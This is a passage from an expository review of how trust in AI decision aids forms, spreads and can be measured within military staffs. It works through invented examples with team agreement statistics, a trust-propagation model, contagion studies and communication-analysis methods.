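Suppose a survey of many five-person staffs produces a within-team mean square of 2 and a between-team mean square of 6. The first is the average variance inside a staff. The second is the variance of the staffs' averages multiplied by five, the number of members. If the staffs did not really differ, both figures would be close to 2. With $n$ members per team,

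$$\text{ICC(1)} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (n-1)MS_W} = \frac{6 - 2}{6 + 4 \times 2} = 0.29$$

$$\text{ICC(2)} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B} = \frac{6 - 2}{6} = 0.67$$

An ICC(1) of 0.29 means that differences between staffs account for 29% of the variation in individual answers. ICC(2) is the reliability of the staffs' averages. If the researcher surveyed five other members of each staff, the new averages would correlate with the old ones at about 0.67.

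The same results can be calculated from variances, using the formulas in Quantargo's *HLM ICC rWG*, a guide to a statistical function. The variance between staffs is (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8 and the variance within them is 2. ICC(1) is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2), and ICC(2) is 0.8/(0.8 + 2/5). Only ICC(2) divides the variance within teams by team size, so averages from large teams can be very reliable even when team membership explains little about any one person's answer. In Bliese's analysis of working hours in 99 US Army companies, ICC(1) was 0.17, lower than in the invented survey, but ICC(2) was 0.92 because the average company had about 55 respondents. With five respondents per company, which is often closer to the size of a staff section, the same ICC(1) would give an ICC(2) of only 0.51.

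These statistics license different conclusions:

- A high $r_{wg}$ lets a researcher describe one staff's average as shared, if bias is not the explanation.
- An ICC(1) clearly above zero justifies treating the staff as something that goes with differences in trust.
- A high ICC(2) justifies using the averages to rank staffs or to relate their trust to something else, such as the errors they let through.

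These indices are not interchangeable. A sample with an ICC(1) of 0.29 may include some staffs like A and others like B. If every member of every staff answered 6, $r_{wg}$ would be 1 for every staff, but ICC(1) would be undefined because the answers would not vary. With a little random noise added, ICC(1) would be about zero. Everyone would trust the aid, but trust would not distinguish one staff from another. For such cases, Chan advises looking for the level at which differences appear. If sections within a headquarters give similar averages but whole headquarters differ, trust in the aid is probably a property of the headquarters. A researcher with a single headquarters can compare only its sections.

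### Round-robin ratings

So far each person has answered one question about the aid. In a round-robin survey, each member rates the aid and every colleague. Suppose staff B did this, rating how willing they are to build on each one's estimates. These invented answers keep the same five ratings of the aid:

| Rater | Aid | Intelligence | Operations | Logistics | Plans | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
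| Intelligence | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Operations | 1 | 6 | – | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Logistics | 4 | 7 | 5 | – | 5 | 6 |
| Plans | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | – | 6 |
| Commander | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| **Average** | **4** | **6.75** | **4.75** | **5** | **4.5** | **5.75** |

The intelligence officer is the most trusted person on the staff but is among those who trust the aid least. If that officer queries the aid, this is fairly reassuring, because colleagues who think highly of the aid will receive its output only after a sceptic has looked at it.

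Swapping the intelligence officer's 2 with the commander's 7 leaves the average rating of the aid at 4 and $r_{wg}$ at −0.625. But the intelligence officer, who decides what enters the estimate, would now accept almost anything from the aid, and colleagues downstream trust that officer too much to check again. A researcher could not distinguish these two staffs using any summary of the first column.

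Each row also shows how highly one person tends to rate colleagues. The plans officer gives an average of 5.5, so the 7 for the intelligence officer is 1.5 points above the plans officer's average. We would learn much less about the particular relationship from a 7 given by someone who gives everybody 7.

The main drawback is the number of ratings. Each of $n$ members rates $n-1$ colleagues and one aid, which makes $n^2$ ratings in total, or 25 in staff B. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, note that single questions make such networks of trust feasible to study, but rating every person and machine still interrupts the work. A single question also can't show why someone trusts a colleague. In a large headquarters, researchers would have to limit the ratings to pairs in which one passes estimates to the other.

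A harder problem is that the researcher must know who rated whom. James and colleagues expected people to choose ratings near the middle of the scale when their answers are not confidential and they have political reasons for caution. A captain rating a colonel has such reasons, so the commander's column might well be the least believable part of a real matrix.

### Whether disagreement hurts a team

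The dispersion model is worth using only if spread predicts something that the average doesn't. Some evidence from human teams suggests that it does. De Jong and Dirks (2012), in *Beyond Shared Perceptions of Trust and Monitoring in Teams*, studied trust between teammates and how closely they monitored one another's work. They called differences in trust within a team "asymmetry" and differences in monitoring "dissensus". In two studies, these differences changed how average trust, average monitoring and team performance were related. An average of 5 would therefore have different implications depending on whether the team's members agree.

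de Jong, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) later tested agreement directly in *Trust Consensus Within Culturally Diverse Teams*. Teams whose members reported similar trust in the team performed better, both among 120 work teams surveyed once and among 95 teams of business students followed over several waves. The second study is more convincing because a single survey cannot rule out that good results brought members' opinions together. Members agreed less in teams with more diverse national cultures, which is a reason to expect more dispersion in a multinational headquarters than in a national one.

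Only a few studies have looked at how much trust varies within a team. *Trust and performance in business teams* (2020) pooled 55 studies of 3,671 teams and found that trust and performance go together, but most such research has measured trust as a team average. The studies of variation are also about trust in people, so they can't show what happens when colleagues disagree about how much to trust a machine.

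Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush (2023), in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed to carry the idea over. They make three propositions:

1. Members of the same team will trust an AI to different degrees, depending on their experience, their understanding of it and their own dispositions.
2. The effect of the team's trust on its work depends on both the level and the dispersion.
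3. Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without punishment, protects a team from the harm that dispersion might do.

The mechanism is plausible. Members who trust the AI to different degrees will judge the same recommendation differently and struggle to agree on what to do with it. If they feel safe, they will explain their doubts, and the team may end up understanding the AI better than if everyone had agreed from the start. But Nols and colleagues offer no data. They also cite de Jong and Dirks as showing that wide dispersion harms performance, but the hypotheses in that work were narrower and concerned how dispersion alters the effects of average trust and monitoring.

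The third proposition would be hard to test in a headquarters, because psychological safety probably affects survey answers as well as the team itself. Junior officers who fear contradicting the commander may also hide their doubts when they fill in the questionnaire. The staff with the least psychological safety could then show the least dispersion in their answers, which a researcher would misread as agreement.

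### When sections ought to disagree

Agreement may be the wrong goal even when people answer honestly. Suppose an aid forecasts fuel consumption correctly 95% of the time but locates enemy units correctly only 60% of the time. Three logistics officers rate their trust in it at 6, and three intelligence officers rate theirs at 3. Across all six, the variance is 2.7 and $r_{wg}$ is 0.33, which indicates weak agreement. Within each section, $r_{wg}$ is 1. If training brought everyone to the average of 4.5, agreement across the headquarters would be perfect, but the logistics officers would trust the fuel forecasts too little and the intelligence officers would trust the enemy locations too much.

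The two sections may be answering different questions. Chan points out that one item can measure different things in different groups, which makes it meaningless to compare the groups' variances. A logistics officer would take "the aid's estimates" to mean fuel tables, while an intelligence officer would think of enemy positions. Naming the task in the item would fix most of this problem, for example "I am willing to base my work on the aid's estimates of enemy positions".

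Disagreement is more worrying among people who use the aid for the same job. If one intelligence officer rates its maps 2 and another rates them 6, at least one is probably wrong about the maps, or knows something the other should hear. So it makes sense to calculate agreement among people who share a task, and to treat agreement across the whole headquarters as mainly descriptive.

Agreement within a task doesn't show that the team's trust is accurate either. If five officers all give 7 to an aid that is wrong 40% of the time, their $r_{wg}$ is 1, but they may be in more danger than staff B, where somebody would at least object. To judge whether trust is at the right level, a researcher needs the aid's error rate on that task as well as the officers' answers.

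### Whether the questionnaires detect change

A team score is only as good as the individual answers behind it, and answers to trust questionnaires may not change when trust does. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines this problem because existing surveys, written about either people or automation, may miss what happens in teams that combine the two.

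The structure of a questionnaire affects the score. One of the most widely used scales, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, has twelve items, five of them about distrust. Researchers usually reverse the scoring of the distrust items and combine all twelve into a single score. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, argued for two scores instead. They gathered 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. The trust and distrust items formed two related but distinct groups, with a correlation of 0.56 after the distrust items were reversed.

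Combining trust and distrust items into one score can make different people look alike. Suppose an officer averages 5 out of 7 on both sets of items, perhaps because they depend on the aid and watch it closely. Reversing the distrust score turns it into 3, and the combined average is 4.2. An officer with no strong views who answers 4 throughout gets 4.0, so a researcher would conclude that the two agree about the aid.

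Still, the evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is weaker than Wright and colleagues suggest. They report that the two-factor model fits well, but their test showed a significant misfit, both in the full data and when they used one questionnaire from each of 91 people. The five distrust items are the only negatively worded ones and come first on the form, so wording and order may explain part of the split between the two factors.

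They then applied the two scores to an experiment in which 20 people each completed four scenarios with a target-recognition aid. In the last condition, participants had to fill in missing parts of the aid's reasoning themselves. The combined score was significantly lower in this condition than in the one where the aid filled in those parts using what it had learned from participants. When trust and distrust were scored separately, trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50, which just missed significance, and distrust did not change significantly. The combined score was better at detecting this change, which isn't surprising, since an average of twelve items usually contains less noise than an average of seven or five.

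Wright and colleagues did find one result that favours separating the scores. The trust items correlated with how reliable people thought the agent was in all four conditions, while the distrust items did so in only one. With 20 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate relationships. For now, it is probably most sensible to report all three scores and use the combined one as the main measure of change.

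A team's average trust score can stay the same even when its members' scores change. For example, staff A and staff B could be the same five people, surveyed before and after the aid made a mistake. Two might trust the aid less because they thought the mistake was damning, while two might trust it more because they thought it had handled the mistake well, leaving the average at 4. A researcher who wants to follow a staff over time therefore has to track the spread of its scores as well as the average, and link each person's answers from one survey to the next.

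That calls for frequent measurement, which is hard to do with long scales. Ficke and colleagues compared methods and rated full scales as more sensitive and reliable than single questions, though this was an informal judgement, not an experimental result. Single questions are quicker, so researchers can ask them during a task. A reasonable compromise in a headquarters would be to ask one question about a named task at each shift handover and use a full scale at the start and end of an exercise.

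## How trust in an aid spreads between colleagues

An officer's trust in a decision aid can change between one shift handover and the next because of what the aid did or what a colleague said about it. Direct experience is what a person learns by using the aid and seeing how its outputs turn out, while indirect experience is what they learn about it from others. Of the three officers behind the plan to advance through the valley, only the intelligence officer, who rated the aid 2 out of 5, had direct experience of it. The plans officer rated it 4 based on what others had said.

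The National Academies committee thought it crucial to understand the organisational and social contexts of human-AI teams. Those contexts include hearsay, which makes survey answers harder to interpret. Suppose eight planners all rate an aid 4 because a major they respect praised it after a training course. The survey shows a high average and perfect agreement, but the ratings reflect only one person's experience of the aid, and the major may not be among the eight. If a software update made the aid much worse, the planners' scores might not change until somebody who used it complained to them.

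### The Trust Inference and Propagation model

In *TIP*, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed a mathematical model that separates the two kinds of experience. They designed it for teams of several people and several robots, but the same equations can be used for decision aids.

In the model, a person's trust in the aid is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution, a probability distribution over that range whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the person's running total of evidence in the aid's favour and $\beta$ the total against it. The expected level of trust is

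$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Each use of the aid adds to these totals:

$$\alpha_{new} = \alpha + s\,p \qquad \beta_{new} = \beta + f\,q$$

Here $p$ and $q$ measure how far the aid succeeded and failed on that occasion, and $s$ and $f$ are the weights this person gives to successes and failures. If a map is simply right or wrong, one of $p$ and $q$ is 1 and the other is 0.

On the model's scale, ratings of 2, 4 and 5 out of 5 become 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the intelligence officer began the week with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, a trust of 0.75, and gives each failure a weight of 4. The first bad map raises $\beta$ to 5, and trust falls to 3/8, or 0.375. The second raises $\beta$ to 9, and trust falls to 3/12, the 0.25 that the officer reported.

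Indirect experience works by comparison. A listener who hears that a colleague trusts the aid more than the listener does gains some evidence in its favour, and one who hears that the colleague trusts it less gains some evidence against it:

$$\alpha_{new} = \alpha + \hat{s}\,w \max(0,\; t_c - t) \qquad \beta_{new} = \beta + \hat{f}\,w \max(0,\; t - t_c)$$

The colleague's trust in the aid is $t_c$, the listener's trust in the aid is $t$, and the listener's trust in the colleague is $w$. The weights $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{f}$ set how strongly this listener responds to good and bad opinions.

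Suppose the plans officer, also at $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, now hears the view of the intelligence officer, whom the plans officer rated 5 out of 5, so $w = 1$. With $\hat{f} = 2$, $\beta$ rises by 2 × 1 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1, and the plans officer's trust in the aid falls from 0.75 to 3/5, or 0.6. If the plans officer had only half trusted the colleague ($w = 0.5$), trust in the aid would have fallen only to 0.67.

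How far someone's trust moves also depends on how much experience they have. A planner with $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 10$ starts at 0.75 too, but the same conversation would lower that planner's trust only to 30/41, or 0.73. So hearsay should sway newcomers most, but a researcher can't tell from a single trust score which of two officers at 0.75 is the newcomer.

If the intelligence officer repeats the complaint the next day, the equations lower the plans officer's trust again, from 0.6 to 0.53, although the aid has made no further mistakes. Real people may discount a complaint they have already heard, but the equations have no term for this.

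Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people who carried out a search task with two drones. Each person rated the drone they had just worked with, the partners exchanged their scores, and each then rated the drone the other had used. The model reproduced these ratings significantly better than a baseline that used direct experience alone.

Some of that advantage was almost guaranteed, because the model has two extra weights to fit and a person who has not been working with a drone has little to go on except the partner's score. The experiment is better evidence that people use a colleague's rating when given it than that the equations describe conversation in general. Officers rarely give each other numerical ratings. They say that the maps were rubbish on Tuesday, which describes a specific failure but doesn't give an overall level of trust.

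### Which colleagues people listen to

If a colleague's influence is multiplied by trust in that colleague, a colleague whom nobody trusts should have no effect. *You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and De Jong, 2025) tested something close to this in two studies. One was an online experiment in which people with work experience judged how trustworthy a software AI was. The other was an observational study with an AI that had a physical body. Its participants had a financial incentive, and the researchers looked at behaviour as well as opinion.

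In both studies, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. This relationship disappeared when participants thought the teammate was less trustworthy.

In this observational study, people's opinions of the machine matched those of teammates they trusted, but not those of teammates they trusted less. This is quite good evidence that teammates influenced each other, at least if the less trusted teammates had seen the same things. Two people who watch the same machine will tend to reach the same opinion without influencing each other, but in that case their opinions should match whether or not they trust each other.

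*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) studied 64 people who worked in pairs, either as friends or as strangers, over 15 sessions of a simulated threat-detection task. Each pair had two drones of differing reliability, and the people made the final decisions. Trust in a drone spread between partners in both groups. Friends trusted each other substantially more than strangers did, but the amount of spread did not differ significantly, which at first seems to be evidence against the multiplication.

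The difference the model predicts may be too small to detect. If $w$ is 0.9 for a friend and 0.6 for a stranger in the plans officer's update, trust falls to 0.61 with the friend and 0.65 with the stranger. A study with 32 pairs in total could easily miss a gap of 0.04. Friendship may also involve the wrong kind of trust, since someone may trust a friend with a secret and still doubt the friend's judgement of drones. If so, a researcher studying a headquarters should ask how much officers rely on a colleague's judgement of the aid, not how well they get on.

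Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of people and AI, where a teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI teammate. They concluded that a trustworthy source can speed up the spread of trust or distrust, through both social and cognitive processes. Interviews can't establish how large that effect is, and people are not always right about what influenced them.

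The teammate who spread the opinion in that study could be an AI. This matters more now that a staff may have several AI agents working on one plan. If one agent describes another's estimate as reliable in a summary, the planner receives an endorsement from a source with no reputation among colleagues, and $w$ is hard to guess.

### Why distrust may travel further

A headquarters contains many teams, so opinions also have to spread from one team to another. *If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To*, by Duan and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with two linked teams and 40 participants in different parts of the United States. Each team had two humans and one AI, and together they flew simulated reconnaissance missions with remotely piloted aircraft. In the usual version of this task, a navigator plans the route, a pilot sets speed and altitude, and a third crew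 member photographs the targets, so no one can do the job alone.

Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, participants formed their view of the AI by working with it. Between teams, they were more open to what others said, particularly when it was negative, even though they favoured their own team when judging how far to trust the person who passed on the opinion.

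If participants filled all four human seats, 40 people make only ten pairs of linked teams. People in the same pair affect one another, so their answers are not independent. If the ICC(1) were 0.29, as in the invented survey of staffs, 40 answers in groups of four would give about as much information about differences between groups as 21 independent answers. The direction of the result is believable, but an experiment this small could not estimate the size of the effect precisely, even if the figures were available.

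In Guo and colleagues' model, the asymmetry is that $\hat{f}$ is larger than $\hat{s}$. With $\hat{f} = 2$ and $\hat{s} = 1$, an officer whose trust is 0.75 loses 0.15 after hearing a colleague's 0.25. An officer with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, whose trust starts at 0.25, gains only 0.08 after hearing a colleague's 0.75.

A report of failure deserves more weight than a report of success when people expect an aid to work most of the time, so it isn't obvious that giving failures more weight is a bias. Suppose an officer thinks an aid is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. Hearing about one correct output should raise the officer's estimate of the chance that the aid is good from 50% to 60%. Hearing about one wrong output should lower it from 50% to 20%, because the poor aid makes four times as many errors.

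If two colleagues complain about the same bad map and the officer mistakes their complaints for reports of two separate failures, the chance falls to about 6%. The officer would then reject much of what the aid produced because of a single error. This could easily happen in a headquarters, where the plans section may hear about the map from intelligence and again from operations, without anyone mentioning that it is the same map.

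Colleagues can also reduce reliance without saying anything about the aid. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people made decisions with an AI model's advice, and some also saw human peers' judgements of the same cases. Those who saw the peers' judgements relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and reliance fell further the more the peers disagreed with it. A second opinion therefore helped people avoid some of the AI's errors but also led them to reject some of its correct answers. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

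Trust or distrust may also spread between colleagues without visibly affecting their work. Duan's CV lists a companion paper, still under review, called *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*. If its results match the title, a researcher who found that distrust had spread through a staff could not assume that the staff's plans had become better or worse.

### Whether colleagues end up agreeing

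Much research on teams assumes that members' trust converges, meaning that their scores become more alike as they work together. This is plausible because talking should bring people's opinions closer. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) point out that the studies behind this assumption usually last hours or days, whereas they had in mind longer missions, such as deep space exploration.

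Renata and Lee built an agent-based model, which simulates individual team members who each follow rules. Members gain their own experience of the automation, hold conversations and take turns to interact, and chance affects each step. Earlier models considered only a person's past dealings with the automation. In the simulation, members' trust did not converge over time, which they report was consistent with data from human participants.

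This behaviour is called contingent because small early differences lead to different end points. When behaviour is convergent, people end up in much the same place whatever happened at the start.

A much simpler example than theirs shows how contingent trust could arise. Suppose a group of officers all start with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which gives a trust of 0.5. They count successes and failures equally, and stop opening the aid if their trust ever falls below 0.5. The aid is right 90% of the time. An officer whose first output is wrong drops to 0.33 and stops, and so misses the many correct outputs that would have followed. In the long run, chance alone leads about one officer in nine to give up on the aid, while the others' trust approaches 0.9.

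Talking with a colleague might lead the unlucky officer to use the aid again. With $w = 1$ and $\hat{s} = 1$, one talk with a colleague whose trust is 0.9 would raise the officer's trust from 0.33 to 0.44, and a second would raise it to just over 0.5, enough for the officer to open the aid again. If the two work opposite shifts and rarely talk, the gap in their trust could last for the whole deployment. Renata and Lee's members diverged even though they talked, so conversation does not always prevent such a gap.

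Guo and colleagues state that trust converges in their model, but this needn't mean that everyone ends up with the same score. Suppose two officers use an aid that is right 90% of the time. The lenient officer gives failures the same weight as successes, while the strict officer gives them four times as much. From direct experience alone, the lenient officer's trust settles at 0.90 and the strict officer's at 0.69. If they fully trust each other and compare views after every output, with $\hat{s} = \hat{f} = 2$, their trust settles at 0.79 and 0.72, which leaves a permanent gap a third the size of the original.

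The two simulations show that trust can diverge under their rules, but they cannot show what happens in a real headquarters over six months. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming and called for work that follows teams over time, which suggests that field evidence is still scarce. A researcher who surveys a staff in its first week and finds that officers disagree about the aid should not assume that the disagreement will fade. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or displays that give the whole team the same feedback on the automation's performance. A shared display seems safer, because a debrief also gives a confident speaker the chance to spread an opinion.

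### Separating experience from hearsay in a survey

Suppose the intelligence officer describes the two bad maps to the plans officer and the commander on two successive days, and isn't swayed by their replies. With the weights used earlier and the commander's rating of 4 for the intelligence officer, the model predicts that both listeners will rate their trust in the aid at about 3 out of 5. The three ratings go from 2, 4 and 4 to 2, 3 and 3, and $r_{wg}$, the measure of agreement, rises from 0.33 to 0.83. A researcher who surveyed the staff only after those talks would find strong agreement and might conclude that the officers had independently reached the same judgement.

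The order of ratings in Guo and colleagues' drone experiment suggests a way round this. A version for a headquarters exercise could run as follows:

1. Each officer privately rates the aid before the daily meeting, for one named task.
2. Each officer reports how many of the aid's outputs they have checked against other evidence since the last survey, and whose opinions of it they have heard.
3. The staff holds its meeting as usual.
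4. Each officer privately rates the aid again, without seeing the earlier answer.

The change in ratings from before the meeting to after it estimates how much the meeting changed officers' trust in the aid, provided that nobody used the aid in between. The ratings from before the meeting are closer to independent, but not fully so if the officers had already discussed the aid with each other.

Asking officers to rate their trust in an aid both before and after a meeting may itself change the result. An officer who has written down a 4 may defend it in the discussion or repeat it afterwards to seem consistent. If enough sections take part, the researcher can have a random half of them answer only after the meeting. A clear difference between the two halves' later answers would suggest that the first questionnaire had altered the result.

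The question about checking outputs matters because people can use an aid without learning how accurate it is. An intelligence officer may ask for maps every day and never find out where the enemy really was. That officer knows the aid's speed and screen well, but may still get their beliefs about its accuracy from colleagues. Asking only "Have you used the aid?" would group this officer with one who compares every map with patrol reports.

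Researchers should report trust ratings separately for users who check the aid's outputs and people who have only heard about it. If the first group averages 2 and the second averages 4, the overall average mostly reflects how many people from each group answered. The gap is useful because it suggests that the people who depend on the aid are not hearing from those who know it.

Timing can help to show whether colleagues influenced each other's trust or simply had the same experience. If a software update makes the aid worse, trust scores should fall first among people who check its outputs. If other people's scores fall a few days later, soonest among those who talk to the checkers, hearsay is the likely cause. If everyone's scores fall on the same morning, they probably all saw the same failure or sat through the same briefing. To make these comparisons, the researcher needs to know when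 each person answered, when the aid is known to have failed, and when people held meetings at which they discussed it.

How people talk to each other may also indicate their trust in an aid. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) used a trained teammate who voiced high, neutral or low trust in an AI, and linked low trust to people echoing more of each other's words.

### Rank

No published study seems to have tested whether rank affects how trust in an AI aid spreads. The experiments with drones and linked teams instead compared friends with strangers, or one's own team with another. Any claim about the effect of rank is therefore a guess based on how headquarters work.

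A commander's rank could matter in at least three ways. Subordinates may give a commander's opinion extra weight because they assume commanders know more, which would raise $w$. A commander also reaches more people, since the whole staff may hear one remark at the morning update, while an analyst's doubts may reach only the next desk. Finally, people may say they agree with a commander when they don't, which would change the trust they report without changing their actual trust.

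Commanders often have the least direct experience of an aid. If rank does amplify an opinion, the view that spreads furthest could come from someone who has never seen the aid make a mistake, and it would most affect officers who have not used it either. Doubts among junior staff would reach the commander only if people with reasons to keep quiet passed them on. These effects would work against the pattern in Duan and colleagues' experiment, and trust might spread more easily than distrust in a headquarters with an enthusiastic commander.

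An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would give half of the officers in an exercise the same short, favourable opinion of an unfamiliar aid, and the rest an unfavourable version. They would attribute the opinion at random to the commander, a peer or a junior analyst. Half of the officers would then rate the aid anonymously and half under their own names. If the commander's opinion affected only the named ratings, officers would be deferring in public while keeping their own view. If it affected the anonymous ratings as well, rank would have changed their trust. It would also be worth telling some officers that the commander had never used the aid, to see whether that made any difference.

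## What a team's communication shows about trust

Trust questionnaires interrupt a staff's work, and officers who answer under their own names may write what the commander wants to read. A staff's routine radio calls, chat messages and meetings show how its members deal with one another, and researchers have tried to infer trust from these without asking questions.

Researchers measure both the flow of a team's communication, meaning who speaks to whom, when and how often, and its content, meaning the words themselves. Flow is usually easier to study because it requires only a log of senders, recipients and times. It may also be the only option in a classified headquarters that won't release its messages.

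### Ten lines about a valley

The table gives an invented exchange between the three officers just after the aid has returned its map showing no enemy in the valley. Each line has a code for what it does.

| Line | From | To | Words | Coded act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander | Plans | "Is the valley clear?" | Asks for a conclusion |
| 2 | Plans | Intelligence | "Is the valley clear on your map?" | Asks for a conclusion |
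| 3 | Intelligence | Plans | "The aid shows no enemy there." | Gives a conclusion and names the aid |
| 4 | Plans | Intelligence | "Where did it get that?" | Asks for a source |
| 5 | Intelligence | Plans | "Drone pictures from last night." | Gives a source |
| 6 | Plans | Intelligence | "Has a patrol checked it?" | Asks about a second check |
| 7 | Intelligence | Plans | "Not yet. I can ask for one." | Reports no check and offers one |
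| 8 | Plans | Intelligence | "Please do. We have an hour." | Requests the check |
| 9 | Intelligence | Plans | "I will, but the map looks right to me." | Agrees, and vouches for the output |
| 10 | Plans | Commander | "Yes, the valley is clear." | Gives a conclusion without its source |

To code the exchange for flow, a researcher needs only the order of the lines and the columns for sender and recipient. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a report for the US Army on measuring teams of people and machines, put such counts into a matrix:

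| Sender | To commander | To plans | To intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | – | 1 | 0 |
| Plans | 1 | – | 4 |
| Intelligence | 0 | 4 | – |

The commander and the intelligence officer never speak to each other, so everything the commander learns about the map comes through the plans officer. The plans officer therefore has high betweenness centrality, a network analysis term meaning that the shortest paths between other people run through them. Identifying such a person is useful in a headquarters because nobody else is in a position to correct what they leave out.

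Recurrence analysis also uses the order of speakers. The researcher compares every turn with every later turn and marks the pairs that have the same speaker. Ten turns make 45 pairs, and here 16 of them match, a recurrence rate of 36%. The researcher then counts the matches that belong to a repeated sequence, such as turns 2 and 3 (plans, then intelligence) matching turns 4 and 5. Analysts call the share of matches in such sequences determinism, and here it is 94% (15 of 16). The same ten turns in a jumbled order might give about 70%. The high figure reflects two people taking turns to ask and answer.

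None of this depends on the topic. The flow figures would be the same if lines 2 to 9 had been about lunch.

### Coding the words

The simplest way to measure content is to count words by category. Many researchers use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that compares a text with dictionaries for categories such as emotion and perception. It's fast and consistent but ignores context. It would count "looks" in line 9 as a perception word, although neither officer has looked at the valley.

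Linguistic style matching compares how often two speakers use function words, the small words such as pronouns and articles that hold sentences together. The usual version has nine categories: articles, personal pronouns, indefinite pronouns, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, conjunctions, negations and quantifiers. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares of each speaker's words that fall into category $i$, then

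$$\text{LSM} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(1 - \frac{|a_i - b_i|}{a_i + b_i}\right)$$

A category scores 1 if both speakers use it equally often and 0 if only one of them uses it.

In the lines they address to each other, the plans officer uses 23 words, three of them articles (13.0%), and the intelligence officer uses 27, two of them articles (7.4%). The score for articles is

$$1 - \frac{|13.0 - 7.4|}{13.0 + 7.4} = 0.72$$

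Personal pronouns score 0.88 by the same method. Negations score 0 because the intelligence officer says "no" and "not" while the plans officer uses none. They differ because one officer asks the questions and the other answers them, which has no obvious connection with trust.

Short messages also make the score unstable. If the plans officer had left out the article, as people often do in chat, and typed "Has patrol checked it?", the score for articles would have risen from 0.72 to 0.90. A researcher would need hundreds of words from each person before a difference of that size meant much.

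Latent semantic analysis compares meaning instead of style. It represents each passage as a point in a space with perhaps a few hundred dimensions, based on which words tend to occur together in a large body of text. Passages on related subjects lie close together even if they share few words, so the method can show whether two sections are discussing the same thing. But it ignores word order, so it places "Is the valley clear?" and "Yes, the valley is clear" at almost the same point, though the first is a question and the second is the claim the commander will act on.

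The last column of the table is an example of hand coding, in which a person labels what each line does. Huang and colleagues proposed codes of this kind for trust. They suggested that repeated checking on agreed tasks, such as "Did you check monitor A? Did you check monitor B?", is a sign of distrust. They also distinguished asking for information (pulling) from sending it unasked to a colleague who will need it (pushing), and hypothesized that teams whose members push more information have more trust. They left both ideas for others to test.

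On that hypothesis, the exchange suggests low trust, because the plans officer learned the source, and that no patrol had checked it, only by asking. Yet a careful officer might ask these questions about every estimate. In line 10, the same officer relies on the estimate, telling the commander that the valley is clear while the check is still outstanding.

Only hand coding picks up that the conclusion in line 10 no longer mentions the aid, the source or the missing check, as line 3 did. But coding a day of staff chat by hand takes far longer than a day, and coders may disagree about lines like the ninth, which agrees to a check but implies that it is unnecessary. A language model could now label most of the messages, with people coding a sample to see how often the labels match.

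### Gunnery crews who mostly took orders

Much of the military evidence on these measures comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, which studied crews of armoured and robotic vehicles around 2020. The crews worked mainly with self-driving vehicles, target-recognition systems and displays, rather than aids that draft plans or answer questions.

Pairs of West Point cadets operated an armed robotic vehicle in a simulation named Wingman, after the Army programme that supplied its software. In each pair, one cadet drove the vehicle and the other fired its weapon, while a retired master gunner from the research team played their commander. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) report in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that they recruited 48 cadets, but no-shows and technical faults reduced the number to 28. Two pairs then ran out of time, which left 24 cadets in 12 pairs.

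Schaefer and colleagues considered latent semantic analysis, style matching and communication flow, but rejected all three for this task. The commander's instructions made up most of the talk. A typical engagement consisted of a report that the gunner had identified a target, an order to fire, and the reply "On the way". Latent semantic analysis and style matching need natural, varied speech, because any similarity between speakers following a script mostly reflects the script. Flow analysis needs some variety in who speaks to whom.

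The researchers instead used the recordings to time when each crew first noticed a target, acquired it, received a command, fired and scored a hit. In the second exercise, crews that hit their targets faster reported more trust in the weapon's automation, with a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust. The researchers call this significant but give a p-value of 0.060. A correlation of that size among 12 crews should give about 0.03, so one of the figures is probably wrong. In any case, the cadets may have trusted the weapon because they had just done well with it. Hit time would then be a cause of trust rather than a sign of it that researchers could use elsewhere.

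### Live fire at Fort Carson

The laboratory also used its methods in trials with real vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied 12 soldiers, eight of whom controlled robotic vehicles from inside crewed ones (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, 2022). They collected gunnery scores, three questionnaires, audio recordings and the soldiers' comments in after-action reviews.

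The soldiers had little trust in the robotic vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. Gunners also rated the vehicles' autonomy poorly, although they had not used the self-driving themselves. Brewer and colleagues thought the gunners might have picked up the drivers' opinion, in which case low trust had spread from one group to the other.

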